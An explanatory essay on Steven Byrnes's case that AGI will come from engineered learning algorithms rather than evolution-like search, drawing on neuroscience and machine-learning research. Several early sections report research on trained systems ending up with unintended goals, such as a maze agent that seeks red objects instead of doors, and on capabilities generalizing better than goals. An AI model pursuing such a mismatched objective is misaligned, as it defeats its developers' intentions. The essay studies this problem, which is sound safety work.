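# Steven Byrnes's argument against evolution as an analogy for building AGI

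## The evolution analogy and the comparison Byrnes prefers

The evolution analogy compares how natural selection produced the human brain with how engineers train AI systems. People who study the risks of advanced AI use it to predict how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come about, and how it might end up with goals that nobody intended. Steven Byrnes, described in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* as "a physicist turned AI safety researcher", argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that AGI will probably not arise the way the brain did. He proposed a different biological comparison, with the genome in the role of source code. By AGI he means a system that can figure out things it does not yet know how to do, not just one that knows how to do many things (Byrnes 2025, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*).

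### Training and its two algorithms

Most of a modern AI system comes from an automatic search rather than from code written by hand. Programmers write a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and give them arbitrary starting values. An automatic procedure then searches for values that make the program perform well. This search is called training, and the program with its final weights is called a trained model.

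Byrnes uses the example of an AI that plays Pac-Man. It takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a sequence of moves. Its makers also supply a reward function, which scores what happens in the game, for example by adding points for eating a dot and subtracting points for running into a ghost. Training the AI on these scores is called reinforcement learning.

The procedure that changes the weights is usually some form of gradient descent. Write θ for all the weights taken together and L(θ) for the loss, a number that goes up as the program does worse (in a game, as it collects less reward). Each step of gradient descent replaces θ with

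θ − η∇L(θ).

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient therefore shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The multiplier η, called the learning rate, is one of a small number of hyperparameters, which are settings that programmers choose and can discuss individually. A large model has billions of weights, too many for anyone to choose or discuss in this way.

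So the inner algorithm plays Pac-Man, and the outer algorithm edits it so that its play tends to improve. The brain has a similar history. Its inner algorithm analyses sensory input and sends out motor commands. The outer algorithm is natural selection, which edits the brain through the genome. Those edits tend to raise inclusive genetic fitness, meaning an organism's success in passing on its genes, including its effect on relatives who share them. This similarity makes it easy to think that gradient descent will one day produce an AGI much as natural selection produced people.

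### The case for the analogy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) puts the comparison in a careful framework. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it searches for nothing, even though people optimized it to keep water in. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and a network it produces might be one too, if the network has come to work by predicting the results of various plans and picking among them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". It has its own objective, which no programmer wrote down, and all anyone knows about that objective is that pursuing it gave good results in training.

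Their toy example is a maze in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and the maze also contains red objects, the agent that seeks red things still navigates well, but it goes to a red object instead of a door.

Humans are the example from nature. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Plants rely on fixed heuristics, but human brains pursue goals, and those goals tend not to include the frequency of one's alleles in the population. Someone who decides not to have children may achieve her own goals while having very low genetic fitness. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny", and offer it as an illustration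 and, to some extent, an existence proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put far more weight on the evolution analogy. In two essays from 2022, which Byrnes quotes at length, they argue that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its goals will. Yudkowsky's reason is that a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, and gradient descent can correct whatever produced them. But if a goal matches the training objective in every training case and differs from it only elsewhere, it causes no error in training for gradient descent to correct.

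Soares tells the same story about apes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to reason about it, they still did not eat or mate for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. By then, humans had used their intelligence to create many options that the ancestral environment lacked, such as ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. The technical term for such a change between the conditions of training and the conditions of use is distribution shift, and here the learners caused it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

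How much follows from the evolution analogy depends on how it is stated. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay by a critic, sets out a version in three steps: evolution corresponds to the loss function on which engineers train a model; humans do not want to minimise that loss; therefore AIs will not want to minimise theirs. This conclusion does not follow, because one case cannot show what every trained mind will be like. But one case is enough to show that heavy selection for something need not produce a mind that wants it, though some critics doubt that humans have strayed very far from genetic fitness. The maze example gives a reason to worry that does not depend on the evolution analogy.

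### Two claims with one name

So far, the analogy has been about how goals go wrong. People also use it to claim that an automated search, rather than human engineers, will invent AGI's design. These two uses are easy to confuse. Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to explain a mismatch of goals, but Byrnes cites their paper as perhaps the most explicit discussion of the analogy as a picture of how AGI gets built.

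Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, distinguished two uses of the analogy in the comments under Byrnes's post. He thought evolution was a good analogy for how a trained system can end up with the wrong objective, but not for the process by which people will make AGI, at least if that meant literally using natural selection to improve AI systems. Byrnes replied that his post was about the process of making AGI. In his *Alignment Newsletter* (2021), Shah reviewed a companion post by Byrnes and similarly separated its "development model", how this type of AGI could come about, from its "risk model", how it would lead to problems.

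Their agreement is narrower than it looks. Shah was setting aside literal natural selection, which few people expect anyone to use. Byrnes groups together every outer search, whether it uses evolution, gradient descent or some other method, so his argument also covers the ordinary way of training neural networks, if that is supposed to produce an AGI by itself. A commenter who had read the post in draft made a serious case against him on this point, arguing that reinforcement learning shapes the large-scale structure of a network in roughly the way evolution shaped that of the brain, so that the first few layers handle vision and a big region elsewhere handles language. The commenter also expected training to eventually shape even how a network updates its own weights.

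Someone can reject the claim about how AGI will be built and still be pessimistic about its goals. Byrnes told another commenter that he was not arguing that nobody needs to worry about AGI safety, and that he had a draft with the working title "Why we're doomed".

### Three ingredients

To have something definite to argue against, Byrnes defines the evolution analogy for AGI development as the conjunction of three ingredients.

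He calls the first ingredient "Outer + Inner". Humans write and run an outer algorithm, which finds an inner algorithm through an automated search. The Pac-Man player and practically every neural network in use have this ingredient.

"Outer As Lead Designer" requires the search to do most of the real design work. In Byrnes's example, the inner algorithm contains its own reinforcement learner, which looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and the humans who ran the search have no idea that it does this. In the comments he gives a more familiar example, a trained image classifier. A person can follow every multiplication it performs on the pixels, correctly conclude that the picture shows a tench (a kind of fish), and still not understand what happened. A search that only picks the number of layers or the learning rate, inside a program that people wrote and understand, does not count.

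The remaining ingredient, "Inner As AGI", is that the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, so it can answer questions without any help from the outer algorithm. People can likewise answer hard questions without waiting for evolution to act over further generations. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, also answers without gradient descent updating its weights, although Byrnes did not think it could become an AGI in that form.

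He is happy to expect an AGI with two of the three, and he describes two ways that could go. Take away "Outer As Lead Designer" and what remains is an automated search over the settings of an algorithm that humans designed. He finds it entirely plausible that such searches will be part of the work, because learning algorithms always involve trade-offs, and sometimes the best way to settle a trade-off is to try many values and see. Take away "Inner As AGI" and the outer algorithm has to keep running while the system thinks. He considers this likely, and it is how he understands human learning. A person who spends ten minutes on a problem relies in the last five on what she learned in the first five; with the learning switched off, she would be like an amnesiac. The general term for learning that never stops in this way is online learning. (There is no third way to consider, because without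 an outer algorithm the other two ingredients have no meaning.)

In both of the combinations Byrnes accepts, people wrote the learning algorithm that the AGI uses to make sense of new things. Only when all three ingredients are present does a search instead produce a learning algorithm that nobody understands. Byrnes thinks this outcome is unlikely, but his claim is only about the learning algorithm. Engineers can understand how a system learns without understanding what it has learned, and when Shah pressed him, Byrnes said he did not believe humans would be able to read an AGI's thoughts.

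### The genome as source code

The comparison Byrnes likes better has three rows. The human genome corresponds to the repository of code that engineers write for training and running the Pac-Man player. What a person learns within a lifetime corresponds to training. The way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained player. Setting the two analogies side by side shows how far each part has moved:

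| In biology | In the evolution analogy | In the genome = code comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent or another automated search | Engineers, with some automated tuning of settings |
| The genome | What the search produces | Source code |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the finished model works out in use, by itself | Training |
| An adult's thought and action | The model after it has worked things out | The trained model |

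The repository specifies how the Pac-Man player learns and what counts as a reward, but not which corners are dangerous when two ghosts are near, which the player learns in training. Byrnes thinks the genome relates to a person's knowledge in much the same way, since it is far too small to spell that knowledge out.

Byrnes's version has no row for natural selection because engineers do its job, which he remarks makes the process "intelligent design, not evolution!" One commenter wanted to restore evolution as a top row, comparing genomes that compete over millions of generations with code libraries that compete over thousands of days in an industry. Another pointed out that the comparison involves three levels, since evolution works on the genome, the genome sets up lifetime learning, and the resulting brain solves particular tasks. An automated search over an AGI's settings would then correspond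 to evolution. Byrnes agreed and expects people to run such searches, but he denies that they amount to much of the design. He wrote that people might have no good explanation for why the learning rate came out at 1.85 in one region of the system and 1.24 in another, but they would still know broadly how the system learns.

Shah said that he liked the evolution analogy and that the comparison Byrnes prefers also seemed fine to him. In his view, natural selection corresponds to the learning algorithm, and the brain corresponds to what the algorithm learns. He considered the fact that the brain also does some learning itself to be an unimportant difference from AI. Byrnes considers this difference central, because he wants to know who designs the part that does the learning.

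### A black box or an engineered learner

Byrnes illustrates the disagreement with an AGI that shares some principles with the human brain. In his account, one part of the brain runs a learning algorithm. It takes in sensory data and rewards, builds a world-model (a learned store of connected concepts for predicting and planning), and chooses actions that it predicts will bring high reward. A separate part calculates the rewards and does many other things. In 2021 he called the learning part the "neocortex subsystem". According to Asterisk, he has since called the two parts the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem.

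In the scenario Byrnes considers unlikely, an automated search discovers the learner and the source of rewards at once, tangled in a single black box. The programmers do not know how the box is organised. They may not even know that it contains these two parts, let alone what the rewards are for.

In the scenario Byrnes expects, engineers build something like the learner alone, through the usual mix of theory, coding, testing and revision. They mostly ignore the rest of the brain, since an AGI does not have to regulate a heartbeat or recoil from spiders. They replace it with their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy and obvious and adjusting it by trial and error until the new algorithm does roughly what they want. His *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes this as a "reward function slot" in the source code, which programmers can fill however they please.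 According to the summary of the companion post in Shah's newsletter, Byrnes expects most of the research effort to go into the learning and comparatively little into choosing the right reward.

Byrnes bases his forecast on how engineers have worked in the past, how long each round of an evolution-like search would take, and how slowly a black box would run, not on safety. He wrote that he had no idea which scenario would make it easier to develop a safe and beneficial AGI, and that he saw very difficult problems with goals in both. But the problems differ, so he wanted researchers to put more of their effort into planning for the more likely scenario.

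## Whether engineers or automated search will design the learning algorithm

Byrnes begins with the precedent of engineers who wanted to build a machine that flaps its wings. They studied flying animals and aerodynamics, built things, and fixed what went wrong, rather than simulating generations of body plans and keeping the best fliers. Byrnes expects people building human-level machine intelligence to work the same way. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he adds that people invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, so they will presumably write the one behind AGI too.

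One commenter answered that machine learning is unlike aircraft design because it already depends on enormous automated searches. The commenter argued that trained models had improved greatly while the outer algorithms had changed little, so later successes might well come the same way. Byrnes partly agreed, writing that roboticists probably wouldn't think of evolving a flapping robot even if that were the best method, but machine learning researchers would. He also pointed out that people had changed the outer algorithms by inventing the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and he expected more inventions like it.

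Byrnes argues that automated search is suited to designing algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand. Image classifiers, which search already produces, meet both conditions, because they can run thousands of times a second and have to capture details like the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither, because a single run may take weeks on a supercomputer and, Byrnes thinks, it works by a few general principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again.

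The point about cost is hard to dispute. The point about simplicity is a guess about what intelligence requires, and the person who read the post in draft (probably Richard Ngo, one of two people Byrnes thanks for comments) disagreed with it. He expected the outer algorithm to determine most of what happens inside the modules even if people wrote in a few big ones, and he compared this with the hundreds of distinct regions that most human brains share. Byrnes guessed that a plan for connecting such regions takes hundreds or low thousands of bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. He thought some mixture of automated search, neuroanatomy and trial and error could supply that many.

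### Learning algorithms found by search

The post's harshest commenter called it "strawmanish" and listed research on evolving learning algorithms that Byrnes had left out. The list included AutoML-Zero, which assembles learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021). The commenter asked why the 2021 paper did not count as a search inventing temporal-difference (TD) learning, the sort of thing Byrnes had implied never happens.

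TD learning is a standard way to learn from reward. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it compares this estimate with the reward r it has just received plus its estimate for the next situation, s′. In a well-known version called DQN, the loss is

L = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q′(s′, a′)))².

The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, γ discounts later rewards, and Q′ is a separate copy of the estimate.

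Co-Reyes and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design the loss function L. Each candidate was a graph of at most 20 operations. From a population of 300 candidates, the search repeatedly drew 25 at random, copied the best one with one operation changed, and replaced the oldest member of the population with the copy. It scored each candidate by training an agent with it, starting with balancing a pole on a cart to eliminate hopeless candidates early. The search evaluated about 20,000 candidates in roughly 72 hours on 300 processors. Starting from random graphs, it arrived at TD learning. Starting from DQN, it found two new losses that beat DQN and also worked well on Atari games, which were unlike any of the search's training tasks.

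Byrnes replied that to run the winning algorithm he would have to write "probably many thousands of lines" of code, all of it based on what people know about reinforcement learning. The search supplied only the loss, which by his calculation contains at most 104 bits of information. The researchers had designed the search space to include existing algorithms, and they could write down the new losses and explain why they made sense. This is a good answer about Co-Reyes and colleagues, but it would work less well for AutoML-Zero, where people supplied less of the structure. Byrnes did not discuss that system.

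The same commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit computing power outperform hand-coded knowledge. Byrnes read the lesson as a warning against hand-coding facts about the world, such as "tires are black". He did not think it applied to writing learning algorithms, since people wrote the algorithms behind every success Sutton cites.

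Newer searches start from working programs. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite up to five parts of existing reinforcement learning programs, including the losses and the handling of exploration. The evolved programs beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32% to 84% across three families of algorithm. When the search started from stronger open-source programs, it still improved all nine tasks, but the median gain was only 2.6%, so weak starting points probably explain a good part of the larger gains. People can also read the evolved programs, which helped the researchers on one task where the search had stalled. They saw that the winning program had kept an ordinary loss that nearly every other winner had replaced, concluded that the search had explored too little, and restarted it from a stronger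 program, which led to a gain of 27%.

In 2021 Byrnes wrote that people would invent, program and understand the learning algorithm, as if these went together. In *RLDiscover*, a language model does much of the inventing and programming, but people still understand the resulting algorithm, which makes it quite different from the inscrutable black box he was arguing against.

DiscoRL, a 2025 system by Oh and colleagues, is a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument. According to Li and colleagues, it learns an update rule in the form of a neural network, so there is no short formula to read. As far as Byrnes knew, attempts to learn a learning algorithm from scratch had not led to state-of-the-art results, and he took this as evidence for his view. The *‘meta-learning’ directory* on gwern.net lists the DiscoRL paper, whose title describes its algorithms as state-of-the-art, next to a commentary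 by Lehman called "AI Discovers Learning Algorithm That Outperforms Those Designed by Humans". An update rule is only one part of a learner, but Byrnes's argument from a lack of good results no longer works.

### Five ways to acquire knowledge

Precedent aside, Byrnes asks how a system would come to understand the world, which for him means turning raw input into an ever-growing web of concepts that build on one another. He sorts the possibilities into five cases:

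1. The inner algorithm can do this only while the outer algorithm keeps running.
2. The inner algorithm does it alone, starting from nothing, and developers restart it from nothing after every edit.
3. The inner algorithm could start from nothing, but developers usually carry its knowledge over from one version to the next.
4. The inner algorithm needs some knowledge to start with, and people build that knowledge by hand.
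5. The inner algorithm needs some knowledge to start with, the outer algorithm builds it, and the inner algorithm then extends it alone.

Case 1 is online learning, which Byrnes thinks AGI will probably use. Suppose a system expects demand curves to slope down and then reads that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. It has to work out a subtler view that fits both, and later thinking can build on that view. In Case 1, the same algorithm does this whether the system is in training or in use. Under the evolution analogy, two different algorithms would have to do it, the outer one during training and the inner one during use.

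Byrnes quickly rules out cases 3 and 4 because, he argues, moving knowledge between versions or writing it in by hand requires people to design the structure that holds it, which determines much of how the AGI works. Another commenter suggested letting evolution copy pieces of a learned brain into the next generation. Byrnes doubted that a search could easily tell which pieces were knowledge and which were the learning algorithm, especially if the two were mixed.

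Byrnes thinks evolution produced people through Case 2, since a genome carries little or no knowledge of the world. The difficulty with this approach is that each run takes a long time. A child takes years to acquire common sense, and Byrnes supposes that an early, barely working AGI would need at least weeks or months per run. He would not be surprised if a run took more than a year.

If a run takes one month, for example, ten years allow 120 successive edits. If developers test 1,000 variants each month and keep the best, each choice supplies about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The total after ten years is about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, roughly two lines of program text. By Byrnes's guess, that might be enough to lay out the regions of a cortex, but it is far too little to design an unfamiliar learning algorithm from scratch. In any case, he expects that programmers would do ordinary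 engineering rather than wait, inspecting each run, forming hypotheses and trying small tests.

Ten bits per round is also a high estimate, because test results are noisy. Li and colleagues trained one evolved program three times on a simulated task of picking up and placing an object, changing only the random seed, and it scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

A developer could get around this calculation in two ways. One is to find small, quick tests that predict how a learner will do at full scale, as Co-Reyes and colleagues tried to do with their simple tasks, and then run thousands of rounds. The other is to generate better variants for selection to choose from. The 10 bits measure only what selection adds, so if a language model that has absorbed the research literature drafts the 1,000 variants, most of the design knowledge is already in the drafts. Such a search could go much further than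 Byrnes's count suggests, though it would also look a lot like his "usual engineering approach" with an AI as the engineer.

### The cost of running a black box

Even if a search did find the right algorithm, Byrnes expects it to run slowly. Two networks with the same architecture perform nearly the same low-level operations, mostly matrix multiplications, whatever they have learned. A hand-written sorting program, compiled for the chip, performs quite different operations. If an AGI needs to sort a list or store something in memory, and its programmers don't know this, the search has to build these functions out of matrix multiplications, which could make them several orders of magnitude slower. The commenter who had called machine learning unlike aircraft design thought the slowdown would be far smaller. Developers can choose an architecture that suits their hardware and let training find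 good uses for its operations, and he expected an overhead well under tenfold for practically any algorithm people care about. Byrnes replied that it would be very hard for a plain LSTM, an older type of network, to reinvent tree search, though he granted that nobody would build an AGI from a plain LSTM. Neither side had measurements. Models that can write and run ordinary programs avoid part of the problem, since they can sort a list by calling a sorting routine.

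### A model that starts with knowledge and extends it

Byrnes calls Case 5 probably the weakest link in this part of his argument, and he thinks the evolution analogy might be acceptable if Case 5 came true. GPT-3 already fit the case in part, since gradient descent had filled its weights with knowledge and it could figure some things out while in use. Byrnes grants that the full version is possible, because a snapshot of an adult brain, run forward in time, would be an example. He gives two reasons to doubt that training will produce one.

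One difficulty with using automated search to design a learning algorithm is that the search can reward prior knowledge instead of the ability to learn. Suppose the training task is to read a biology textbook and answer quiz questions. A model can succeed by learning from the book during the task or by already knowing biology when the task begins. The more it knows at the start, the less the training pushes it to become a good learner. Taking the book away would reward knowledge alone, but Byrnes could not see how to reward learning alone, since prior understanding makes every learning task easier. Evolution avoided this difficulty because the genome is too small to store much knowledge.

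Ordinary text prediction partly avoids this problem. A new document contains names, definitions and events that no earlier training could have put in the weights, so a model predicts the second page better if it has made use of the first. Training on such text therefore rewards even a model that knows a great deal for learning from what is on the page. It is less clear whether it rewards the long, cumulative learning Byrnes has in mind, because most documents don't require a reader to build up a new field.

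His other reason is that developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice. Gradient descent must build an open-ended understanding of the world and store it in the weights. The trained model must then do the same by a method no human wrote, storing the results in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing input. Byrnes expects developers to manage the first, struggle with the second, and leave the outer algorithm running, which would put them back in Case 1.

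Rohin Shah disputed this in the comments. He argued that GPT-3 was already learning during use, in a way nobody had designed. It could perform an unfamiliar task after reading a few examples, and the processing it did on those examples was essential to its answer. Byrnes compared this to understanding a "banana hat". A person who has never seen one can grasp the idea at once by combining what she knows about bananas and hats, without any lasting change to her brain. He argued that linear algebra is different because it has too many new concepts that build on other new concepts for anyone to learn it without changing synapses.

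Shah answered that this might be true of people but not of machines. An AI could learn linear algebra by reading and editing an external memory while its weights stayed fixed. He also doubted that people meet Byrnes's standard of building ideas on ideas without limit, especially when they have no paper.

Byrnes argues that the problem with notes is less their capacity than how they are organised. Someone who takes a job repairing bicycles soon learns thousands of connected things, such as how a loose chain looks, how it feels to the rider, and that touching it makes fingers greasy. Each piece of knowledge comes to mind only when it is relevant. A growing pile of notes doesn't work this way, and a person who relies on one gets bogged down and misses things.

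Shah reduced the dispute to whether a reasonably efficient AGI could exist that does not change its own weights after training. He thought it could. Changing weights all the time might be the most efficient method, but he would be surprised if it were many orders of magnitude more efficient. He expected developers to alternate between training a system and using it for days or longer. Byrnes wanted to replace "efficient" with "effective" because he thought a system that could not add to its own structured knowledge would be limited in what it could do, however much computing power it had.

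The draft reader took a position between the two. He agreed with Byrnes that it would be odd for a system to hold English in its weights and French in a separate memory, or to keep an old fact in its weights after reading a correction. He therefore accepted that an AGI would change its weights in use, but thought the most likely mechanism was a new update method that training itself had discovered. If developers simply continued gradient descent at a lower learning rate, he would move somewhat towards Byrnes's view. He would also stop considering evolution a good analogy if the useful systems turned out to be task-specific ones with a huge stock of built-in knowledge, because training would then resemble how people learn skills during their lives.

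The commenter who expected a small overhead also thought that the weak record of learned learning algorithms justified only a modest change of view. He suggested that producing an AGI this way might take 10³³ operations, a hundred thousand times more than the 10²⁸ he might otherwise have estimated. He did not conclude that the approach would fail.

### Fixed weights in 2025 and 2026

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025), Byrnes restated his view that open-ended learning requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and continually building new ideas on those that survive. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out with more and better mathematics than they took in, without being given any new data.

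Machines can do something similar when an outside check does the selecting. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, could improve at chess by playing itself because its software included the rules and could recognise checkmate. In mathematics, the program Lean can confirm that a formal proof is correct, so an AI can propose proofs and learn from the ones that pass. But people built up mathematics without proof checkers, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Discernment improves with practice, and it also works, though less reliably, in law, military strategy and philosophy, where no checker exists.

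Byrnes objected that language models' selection does not accumulate, though he did not deny that they have discernment. A person who notices a mistake can remove it from her lasting knowledge, and a scientific community removes it from the next textbook. A language model could build on its corrections only within its context window, the limited text it can take in at once, or through further training by its developers. He said that no public model had all three elements "to any significant degree", but allowed that this could change within a year.

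The 2026 search by Li and colleagues accumulates findings in another way. After each round, their system writes short notes in ordinary language on what set the winning programs apart, and it records ideas that failed. It adds these notes to the language model's next prompt, so later rounds build on earlier ones. The findings are stored as text, outside the model's weights, much as Shah suggested they could be.

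This is accumulation on a small scale. The notes come from a search for better ways to learn a single task, and they cover far less than the thousands of connected things a bicycle repairer knows. They do not show whether a much larger store of notes would stay usable, which Byrnes doubted.

The selection also comes from outside the language model. The system trains an agent with each new program, scores the result, and uses the scores to select which ideas to keep. Byrnes had already accepted that AI can make open-ended progress where an outside check can substitute for discernment. A harder test would be whether a model can spend months on a question in economics or military strategy, drop its own bad ideas without being told which they are, and end up with better judgment than it started with.

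## What the genome can specify and what a brain must learn

Comparing the genome to source code only works if the genome contains instructions for learning and very little of what a person ends up knowing. Byrnes's quickest argument for this is about size. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *AI and Genomics Futures*, gives the length of the human genome as over 3 billion bases, and the usual figure is about 3.1 billion. There are four kinds of base, so each carries at most two bits, and the whole genome carries at most

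3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or roughly 0.8 GB.

By Byrnes's figure, the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has over 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons). If each stored one bit, the total would be 12.5 TB, about 16,000 times the size of the genome.

Byrnes later added a correction to *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, crediting a reader called Aysja with the point that the number of synapses does not measure stored information. For example, 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thought that "almost all" of a person's knowledge must come from learning, even on extremely conservative assumptions, but he did not give the calculation, which would probably have supported him. If only one synapse in a thousand stored a bit, the total would be 12.5 GB, still 16 times the size of the genome, which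 also has to specify the rest of the body.

So the genome cannot list the connections in an adult's brain one at a time. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that people start life with instincts but "literally zero" knowledge, in the sense of a web of linked concepts. The text of several hundred long books would fit in 0.8 GB, so the genome's size cannot show whether any of it describes the world. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes the genome as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm, which complicates the comparison with code. This is more of a problem for the word "code" than for the size comparison, because the number of bits limits how much the DNA sequence can specify, however cells use it.

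### Learning from scratch

Byrnes makes a fuller case in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of his online introduction to brain-like AGI, which he last revised in January 2026. By his definition, part of a brain learns from scratch if its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random output, and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. A neural network with random starting weights and an empty flash drive both fit this definition.

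Byrnes hypothesizes that over 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. These parts include the cortex (in a broad sense that includes the hippocampus) and the striatum beneath it, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum at the back, which makes up about another 10%. He originally said 96%, but in 2024 he excluded the thalamus and the pallidum because he thought they also did other things.

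In Byrnes's account, the cortex learns from scratch but is not a blank slate. The genome supplies the rules for how its connections change and what signals it sends out at any moment. It also supplies a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as learning rates, which can differ between regions and change with age. Byrnes writes that the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch, though he doubts that its algorithms vary that much. The reward function is also innate, but it comes from outside the cortex.

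An animal can learn from scratch something most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to recognise a good song but not to sing one. It could learn to sing by trial and error, using its inborn ability to judge each attempt. Conversely, some hardwired circuits change with experience. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a circuit in the hypothalamus that Byrnes compares to a counter in a computer program. He does not count this as learning from scratch, since the circuit adjusts perhaps one number, while a learning algorithm may adjust millions.

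### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which consists of the parts that learn from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the next chapter, *Two subsystems*, he compares the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call "business logic", code for specific practical requirements, such as which forms a company must attach to its tax return in Texas. An animal's requirements include contracting the right muscles to vomit and getting goosebumps in the cold. When an animal is short of food, the Steering Subsystem makes it hungry, cuts back its growth and fertility, and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food.

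These rewards steer learning. Byrnes thinks that humans and squirrels have vaguely similar learning algorithms but that, to oversimplify, humans get rewards for high social status and squirrels get them for burying nuts in the autumn.

The Steering Subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A dark shape that expands overhead is often a bird about to attack, so a mouse should run from it. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do this, so it cannot connect them to the circuit for running away. Instead, the genome specifies a cruder detector in the brainstem and connects that to the circuit. Byrnes says he would put two visual systems in an AGI too, though some people see the brain's two as clumsy design.

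Counts of cell types fit this division. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) split the brain in the same way and use the same two names. They use atlases that classify cells across the whole mouse brain by gene activity. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types of neuron. Different areas of cortex mostly contain the same types. Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system can grow by adding copies of the same parts, while each innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, uses dozens of muscles in sequence and must be coordinated with breathing.

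This is good evidence that evolution put much of its specialised design outside the cortex, but weaker evidence that the cortex starts out without any knowledge built in, because a few cell types could still have useful connections at birth.

### Newborns, cortical areas and granule cells

If Byrnes is right, anything useful a newborn does without learning it must come from the Steering Subsystem. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes control slowly over the first year and beyond. But he finds research on newborns hard to trust. Researchers have argued for decades about whether babies imitate adults who stick out their tongues, since babies also stick theirs out in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has also had about 4 million waking seconds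 in which to learn.

A brain may also have learned in the womb, which makes Byrnes's hypothesis hard to test. A commenter who knew the neuroscience pointed out that when researchers keep an animal's eyes closed from birth, neurons in its cortex still respond to lines at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this was true without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that cross the retina before the animal has anything to see and might serve as practice data. The commenter replied that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex. This fits Byrnes's hypothesis, but if the genome produces the data that the cortex trains on, the result is not very different from innate knowledge of lines.

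Byrnes also cites the similarity between areas of the cortex as evidence that the cortex runs a learning algorithm. The areas handle tasks as different as vision, language and planning, yet he believes they all run roughly the same algorithm with different settings and connections. The six-layered cortex shades gradually into an older, three-layered kind, as he would expect if both ran variants of one algorithm. Such a gradual change would be hard to explain if the algorithms were unrelated, since nobody could turn a sorting program into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes and have something useful at every step. A single learning algorithm can do very different things when it gets different inputs, and Byrnes cannot see how else to explain a uniform cortex. Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform it is, though, and one commenter said that areas differ in how they develop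 as well as in thickness.

Byrnes's most unusual argument concerns the cerebellum's granule cells, which number about 50 billion and make up more than half of the brain's neurons. They seem to mix incoming signals in an enormous number of combinations, and the cells that receive these mixtures use whichever ones prove helpful. Byrnes thinks that within any small cluster, granule cells connect to inputs at random. If so, evolution could not have built in knowledge of what each mixture means, and the receiving cells have to learn it.

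Storing even one bit per granule cell would take about 6 GB, eight times the size of the genome, though a regular rule could specify all the wiring with far less information. Better evidence comes from fruit flies, where similar cells are wired differently in genetically identical individuals. Byrnes is not sure the same is true of vertebrates. The commenter conceded the point for the cerebellum and the flies but not for the cortex, where connections between layers are quite specific.

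Byrnes says that most of his confidence in the hypothesis comes from years of assuming it and trying to explain facts about psychology, rather than from any of this. He keeps finding explanations that satisfy him, but others would have to read those explanations to judge them.

### The case for more innate knowledge

Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby to disagree strongly. In their tradition, the mind consists largely of modules that evolved for particular tasks, and learning mostly adjusts them and fills in details. Byrnes also believes in many innate drives, which narrows the dispute. For the opposing view, Byrnes refers readers to chapter 5 of Pinker's book *The Blank Slate*. In a comment under *The heritability of human values*, apparently by Byrnes, the writer recalls having no complaints about the rest of the book.

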